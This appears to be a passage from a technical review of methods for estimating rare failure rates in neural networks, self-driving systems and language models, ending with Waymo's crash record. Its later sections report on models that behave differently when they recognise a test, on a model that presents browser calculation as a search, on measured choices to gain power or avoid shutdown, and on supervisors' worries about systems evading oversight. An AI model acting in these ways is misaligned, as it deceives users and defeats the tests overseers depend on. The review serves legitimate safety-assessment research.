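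Step 4 takes the most computation. With 1,000 small steps per copy, each round takes 10 million evaluations of the network, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 60 million, which is not much better than plain sampling. But estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes only twice as many, whereas plain sampling would need 100 trillion. Webb and colleagues found that 100 small steps worked about as well on a small network, which would reduce the number of evaluations to a tenth.

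One test of splitting used a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for *formal verification*, which proves mathematically whether any input in a given region can violate a stated property. Of 500 properties, 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

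Engineers also use splitting on whole driving systems. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review done with industry practitioners, recommends a version that generates increasingly dangerous traffic situations from a distribution learned from real data. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a situation has many variables.

### From local tests to a probability of failure

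The probabilities in Webb and colleagues' image experiments describe what happens when random noise disturbs one particular picture. To obtain a pfd, an assessor has to combine many such results according to how often each kind of input occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, propose dividing the space of possible inputs into cells, each so small that all the inputs in it should have the same correct label. If wᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, then:

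pfd = Σ wᵢλᵢ

The assessor estimates each cell's share from a sample of operational data, which does not need labels. The assessor then estimates the failure probability within each cell by plain sampling or splitting.

Suppose a network that recognises traffic lights has only three cells, and the assessor has no data on the third. A cautious assessor assumes that the network always fails there:

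| Cell | Share of real inputs | Probability of failure | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dusk | 4.99% | 10⁻⁴ | 4.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun behind the light | 0.01% | Unknown, assumed to be 1 | 100 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 100% | | 106 × 10⁻⁶ |

The untested third cell contains one input in 10,000 but accounts for 94% of the total, so more tests in daylight would make almost no difference. To claim a pfd below 10⁻⁵ without testing that cell, the assessor would have to show that it contains no more than about four inputs in a million.

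The space of real images has too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common cells until they cover, for example, 99% of real inputs, and assuming either the worst or an average result for the rest. At 99% coverage, assuming the worst makes the estimated pfd at least 1%, which is far too high for safety-critical use. Assuming an average result treats unusual inputs as no harder than common ones, which an assessor should doubt.

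Their experiments did not reach low probabilities either. On an artificial dataset with two numbers per input, they tested all 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%. Without weighting by the profile, the average over the cells was 0.30%, which is lower because errors were concentrated where inputs were common. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they tested the 23,000 most common cells, which at nearly seven seconds each would take 43 hours in sequence. The estimate was 23%, much higher than the network's 8.5% error rate on the ordinary test images, because random disturbances of the photographs caused many more errors.

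Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method by testing a random selection of cells and taking a weighted average. This makes the method feasible for images, but they build the cells around existing data, so the selection can't include conditions missing from that data, such as low sun in the example.

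### Errors in the simulator and the profile

More simulation runs reduce only the sampling error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed limit on this error after a finite number of runs, but no such guarantee covers the error from a simulator that misrepresents the world.

The estimate depends directly on the assumed profile. In the braking example, if drivers actually brake hard once in 1,000 encounters rather than once in 10,000, all the weights are ten times too small, and so is the estimate. The simulations would look exactly the same with either frequency, so an assessor who learns the correct one can recalculate the weights without running the tests again.

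The probability of a rare event also depends on the extreme values of a distribution, which ordinary data hardly constrain. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of more than five standard deviations is about 80,000 times rarer than one of more than two. If the probability were instead inversely proportional to the cube of the deviation, the larger deviation would be only about 16 times rarer. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) tested how much this matters by simulating traffic with two models of how drivers deviate from their expected behaviour. The model based on a normal distribution consistently underestimated real crash rates. The other used a *shifted power law*, whose tail falls more slowly, and gave crash rates consistent with real data for both human drivers and automated cars.

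Assumptions about timing can matter just as much. Warner and colleagues draw a new position error from a normal distribution at every time step. Under this assumption, the chance that ten errors in a row all exceed two standard deviations in a given direction is about 4 in 10¹⁷. If a single error instead lasted for all ten steps, the chance would be about 1 in 44. They argue that their noise is an upper limit because a sensor that meets its specification would have smaller errors, but that argument covers the size of each error, not how long it lasts.

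The closest agreement between simulated and recorded crash rates comes from Liu and colleagues. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates agree partly because the researchers repeatedly adjusted how likely the simulated drivers were to make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

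Even an independent match for human drivers would not validate the simulator for an automated car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate to within 10⁻⁹. A new policy then has a 10⁻⁸ probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulator does not model their confusion, its estimate for the new policy will be wrong. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. That seems too strong for common situations, such as following another car, where engineers can compare simulated and real behaviour many times, but it is much more convincing for rates around 10⁻⁸, where real data are scarce.

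Simulated traffic can also be more dangerous than real traffic, which could make estimates of a driving system's crash probability too high. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), many simulations of dangerous encounters leave out real drivers' emergency responses before a collision, such as last-second braking.

The largest omission in these driving studies is perception. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding objects, both in the simulator and in track tests of a real car. Autoware's estimated crash rate therefore includes no crashes caused by failing to detect an object. Feng and colleagues modelled road layouts and moving vehicles but not weather. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that even tests combining a real vehicle with simulated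 surroundings fail to capture sensor noise and changes in lighting. Those are among the conditions that matter most for a network that has to recognise pedestrians.

### Failures that the search does not reach

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the test can produce every encounter in which the system might fail, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car in the braking example has a second fault, unrelated to hard braking, that causes a crash in four encounters per million. The true probability of a crash is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. Because the tester devotes half the runs to hard braking, the second fault appears in only two runs per million. There is a 96% chance that it does not appear in 20,000 runs. The tester then reports about 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 10% and no sign that anything is missing. In the other 4% of cases,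 a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, which brings the average over many repetitions up to the correct value.

A search can lead to an underestimate of the crash rate even when it appears to be going well. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network on data collected using its own latest strategy. The network caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed strategy.

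The test by Liu and colleagues has a related weakness. It judges how dangerous a manoeuvre is by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash, but an automated car may fail in situations that a human would handle easily. Where the estimated danger is zero, the simulated traffic behaves naturally, so the test finds these failures no faster than plain sampling would.

Splitting can miss failures if the score does not guide the search towards them. It can follow a classifier's gradual loss of certainty as an image gets darker, but may miss a sudden failure on one unusual pattern. Webb and colleagues' algorithm also stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and they warn that it may be unsuitable when an attacker chooses the inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance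 sampling also often returns zero for very rare outputs of language models.

The cell method can miss failures in cells with no labelled data, because it takes the network's most common answer in such a cell as the correct one. If the network consistently mistakes a red light for green there, the method gives a failure probability of zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the network performs very badly would violate their assumption. They suggest paying people to label images from such regions, though this would first require a way to detect them.

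Webb and colleagues could confirm that splitting had missed none of the 172 violable properties because formal verification had already identified them. For a network too large to verify, an assessor can add plain runs to the search and look for new kinds of failure. If none appear, the rule of three bounds the combined probability of all the kinds that the search missed. Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million plain runs, however efficient the search was, and those runs will still miss any failure that the simulator cannot produce.

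## Rare harmful outputs of language models

A tester can send text to a language model and read the answer, so a model that only answers questions can be tested without simulating roads or weather. Testing is still difficult because the number of possible queries and answers is enormous. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time.

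A harmful output may be rare because few queries lead to it, or because it is an unlikely answer to an ordinary query. Suppose two models each give an average of one harmful answer per million queries. Model A always gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and never to the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any query. A test that samples one answer to each randomly chosen query cannot distinguish the two models. But anyone who finds a query that makes model A fail can get a harmful answer every time, whereas a user of model B would need about a million attempts to get one.

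At a million queries a day, either model would give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, the same probability per query would mean about 2,500 harmful answers a day.

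### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) gave the problem its usual formulation, *low-probability estimation*, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The assessor has a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the output. The assessor must estimate how often a random input produces an output with that property, when this happens too rarely for random sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety.

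Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one, two or four layers, so that they could measure the true probabilities. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was that a particular token came out as the model's most probable next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type and selected tokens for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

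Two of the methods use importance sampling, favouring input tokens that raise the target's score. One adjusts each input position separately. The other changes one token at a time, taking all the others into account, and it did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that triggers the event. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network, just before it produces an output. They split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. They then counted how many of these would produce the target token.

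For example, suppose the target appears only if both parts take unusual values, and each does so once in 10,000 inputs. The sample should contain six or seven cases of each, but if they occur independently, it has less than a 0.1% chance of containing both in the same input. Recombination would still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸. However, it assumes independence, which is the same weakness as in N-version programming. If the two unusual values always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁴.

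Importance sampling was the most accurate approach in these tests, followed by recombination. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was hardly better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods that do not search for a triggering input. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a string that looks random. Importance sampling would fail to estimate the probability of a chosen string, because finding an input that produces it is infeasible, but we can estimate that probability by treating the output as random. A dangerous input to a neural network could be similarly hard to find.

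Their test differs greatly from practical safety problems. Real queries are not strings of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Wu and Hilton expect the serious cases to involve long answers or sequences of actions. They suggest assessors could define such events precisely by having a second model judge the output, for example asking it whether a program contains bugs.

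Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) later estimated rare failures over inputs for much larger models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a form of splitting that needs only the models' answers. They estimated how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. However, they generated the prompts from a mathematical distribution based on another model's vocabulary, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different distribution. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the problem.

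Comparing estimated failure rates can reveal differences between models that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates sampling on the inputs where models tend to fail. It found that estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracy above 99.9%.

### Scoring estimates that may be zero

Importance sampling often returns zero for very rare outputs, so researchers who compare methods have to decide how heavily to penalize an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so it gives zero an infinite penalty. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that an assessor could not do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what the assessor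 is trying to find.

Their own rule penalises an estimate p of a true probability q by:

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small positive number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α controls how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large. With any of these settings, an honest estimate of the probability minimises the expected penalty. Parulekar and Liu also rescale the penalties so that the same relative error counts about equally for probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

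The choice of α can change which method comes out best. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half. Their average penalties, after rescaling, are:

| Estimates | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 5 times too high or 5 times too low, equally often | 1.37 | 1.60 |

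The same reversal happened when Parulekar and Liu compared real methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their version of multilevel splitting searches among the model's activations instead of texts. With α at 1.5, it beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events.

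A safety assessor may reasonably prefer estimates that err on the high side. But researchers have observed recombination's tendency to overestimate on only three small models, and it could underestimate on another. Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, it does not guarantee a worst-case estimate.

The rarest cases are also hard to score because the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so an estimate from that many samples has a typical error of 48%. Splitting among activations may also reach some that do not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu recommend their method for diagnosis, not for certifying that a model is safe.

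### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Safety tests often collect only one answer to each harmful query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines what this misses by giving 313 harmful queries from a standard benchmark to five small models. None of the queries used a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers first generated one answer per query by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 random answers per query. A separate model classified each answer as harmful or not.

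| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. This is the share of queries, not of answers, that were harmful at least once. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. The remaining 26% of queries may also produce harmful answers. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers to a query show only that its probability of a harmful answer is below about 3 in 10,000.

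Counting queries with "at least one" harmful answer makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of queries with only harmless answers would appear to have a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, but the low figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how much of the results their mistakes could explain. Even if every answer flagged as harmful from that model were a false alarm, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge might make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's.

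Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a form of importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and reweight the answers to correct for the alteration. An automatic search chooses an alteration strong enough to produce harmful answers but not so strong that the answers no longer resemble the original model's.

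The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The improvement was largest for the rarest bad answers. The method also worked for harmless queries that might lead a model to flatter the user or make things up, although that test used only 20 queries for each problem.

The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 answers would usually contain no harmful example. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which brute force found nothing. For one query, their method gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to realistically check by sampling. The altered model might also fail to produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original can give, in which case the estimate would probably be too low. The method requires access to the model's weights,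 so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a form of splitting to its unfinished answers. At intervals, they group these answers by how likely a harmful ending seems. They copy answers in sparse groups and discard some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, so a poor grouping reduces only its precision. An assessor who later changes the definition of "harmful" can rescore the same samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes the field as still in its infancy.

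Even if the probability of a harmful answer to one query is known exactly, the probability for a reworded version may be very different. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest rewording raised the probability from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for one query and from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for another. A typical rewording would have less effect, since these are the worst of 25 attempts, but a large number of users will phrase the same request in far more than 25 ways.

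### Extrapolating to the riskiest query

Because queries differ so much, a developer who has tested 1,000 of them needs a way to predict the worst among the millions still to come. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are useful even if no answer in the test was harmful, because a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is much more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

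Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the riskiest of n queries would have. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type, for the score −ln(−ln p). The score of the riskiest query then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n, which is equivalent to:

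−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the fit shows that −ln p halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold, which means that k is about 0.30. Halving −ln p is the same as taking the square root of p, so the probability rises very quickly:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Probability of a harmful answer to it |
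|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 0.18 |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 100 test queries, the chance of seeing a harmful one would have been at most 1 in 10,000. Yet among 100,000 queries, the riskiest would produce a harmful answer nearly one time in five. By the same formula, about one query in two million would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

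Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful output when every query gets one answer. This risk can be high even if each query has only a small chance of producing a harmful output, because those chances add up over many queries.

The forecast is sensitive to the fitted line, which is based on only ten points. If −ln p fell by 40% with each tenfold rise in queries instead of by half, the probability at 100,000 queries would be 0.05. If it fell by 60%, the probability would be 0.41. The forecast also depends on the Gumbel assumption, which implies that with enough queries, the riskiest one will produce the behaviour almost every time. If the scores instead followed the one other type of distribution that has an upper limit, the probability could level off well below 1.

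To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten riskiest, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, so the ordinary queries are evidently of little use for predicting the extreme ones.

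A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the possible answers cover many orders of magnitude, but some forecasts must have missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average comes from the same set of forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000.

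In most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate its probability without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the figures understate the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

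The method also worked on behaviour that users had not asked for. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that each gave a model a role in an area such as sales or medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to measure whether the model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead to such a choice were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

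All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. New users, new features and attackers who adapt to the model's refusals can all break this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when it fails. They also tested the law on at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had fitted it to, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

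Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their estimates for individual queries, so they did not have to rely on the probability of one chosen sentence. They could use 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to reliably predict the probability that the rest included one above a given level of risk. The test was probably easier than forecasting in a real deployment, because the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

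Developers might also be able to make a system easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents so that a small set of test tasks better predicts their worst result in use. This would be useful to an assessor only if the training did not make the worst result more harmful.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test queries more like real ones by reusing what people have asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write that answer instead. Another model grades the result for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it has used. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the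 same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses replayed conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of the cases where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 54%. The median error in the method's predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

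For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. The replay method was more useful for the rates that did change. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

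OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for this, as in importance sampling. But that would not help with failures caused by new features that nobody used in the old conversations.

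Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old data. This result may not hold for models that carry out long tasks with tools or models from other companies.

Their graders have the same weakness as Angell and colleagues' judge, and comparing rates before and after release does not reveal it. If a grader overlooks a kind of deception in both sets of conversations, the predicted rate will match the rate measured after release, but both will be too low. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, which would become less informative if future models stopped revealing their intentions in it.

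### Models that behave differently when tested

A test can be misleading if the model recognises it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. These results don't show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In tests of its alignment, however, between 1.2% and 26.8% of its written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

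Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real conversations, but in only one in a million conversations that it recognises as tests. A developer who runs 10,000 conventional tests will almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate, and more tests without failures would push the bound even further below it. If the developer instead replayed real conversations and the model mistook 5% of them for tests, the measured rate would be about 0.95 in 1,000, close to the true rate.

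Replaying conversations would not be enough for a model that misbehaved much more rarely. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped fund Angell and colleagues' work, includes low-probability estimation in its research agenda. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system trying to evade human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare situations where supervision would predictably fail. AISI invites researchers to develop better methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and wants to know whether such methods could help construct situations in which a system would behave maliciously.

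The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using a network's internal workings to estimate how likely it is to act catastrophically. A harmful model that behaves well in tests, even one that is very good at recognising them, should occasionally mistake a test for real use. Testers might never find an input that causes this mistake, but their way of generating inputs would still have a tiny chance of producing one. A harmless model should have a far smaller chance of taking a catastrophic action, because such actions are usually too complicated to happen by accident. If researchers could estimate these probabilities, they could tell the two models apart without ever seeing a failure.

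In the centre's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features inside the network are active together. If each is independently active in 1% of cases, the probability of a catastrophic action is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a model that deliberately pursued a harmful plan might activate all 20 at once. The true probability would then be the probability that the model adopts the plan, which could be far higher. The method would therefore have to detect the plan, or whatever else activates the features together. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic action, which the centre says nobody yet knows how to build.

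When the centre published the proposal in 2024, its experiments had not improved on importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method has since improved on it by working with activations, but only for single tokens in models with at most four layers.

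## Records of systems in use

Once a system is in service, its failures occur under real conditions, so an assessor does not need a simulator or an assumed operational profile. The assessment still requires a complete count of failures, a count of uses and a fair standard of comparison. Records of driverless taxis come closest to providing all three. The taxi operator Waymo publishes its mileage, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires it to report its crashes.

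### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for the human drivers. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it includes injuries to people outside the car.

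| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It then raised the human injury crash rate because, by a government estimate, drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual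 averages.

The record is long enough to compare most types of crash separately. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 recorded and 169 expected. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, but this difference was too small to be statistically significant.

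### Who has checked the figures

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported 22% of them, including 64 crashes of Waymo's cars in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

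The study's injury results agree with Waymo's even though it did not use Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, which is good evidence that the adjustment does not create the advantage. However, the study did rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues also note that about half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's advantage is just as large for crashes in which an airbag deployed.

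The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.27 in San Francisco, or about 1.96 and 1.87 after allowing for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is almost the same, at 1.95, but its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, probably because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. If Waymo had used the lower rate for San Francisco, its overall advantage would have been about 71% instead of 82%. The exact percentage is therefore debatable, but the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes depends little on the benchmark.

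Waymo reports that an insurance study covering 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general. It also reports 90% fewer than for recent models, which suggests that the difference isn't simply due to Waymo's cars being newer than most. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which led Waymo's earlier insurance study, worked with the company on this kind of research.

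Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined the causes of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and led to an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and plausibly bore some responsibility. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. However, the crash descriptions come from Waymo's own reports.

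Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, a Waymo took a wrong turn onto a freeway that it was not approved to use and stopped in a lane. An SUV driving around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No vehicle touched the Waymo, so such a crash does not count towards its crash rate. Waymo says it excludes these crashes because police records do not count untouched human-driven vehicles either. This is fair if both kinds of driver cause such crashes equally often, but a car that tends to stop in awkward places may cause more of them. Crash data also miss other kinds of harm. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

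### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through the end of 2024. The website Humanoid Liability lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 involving an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo. According to Boing Boing (2025), Waymo said that its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove away.

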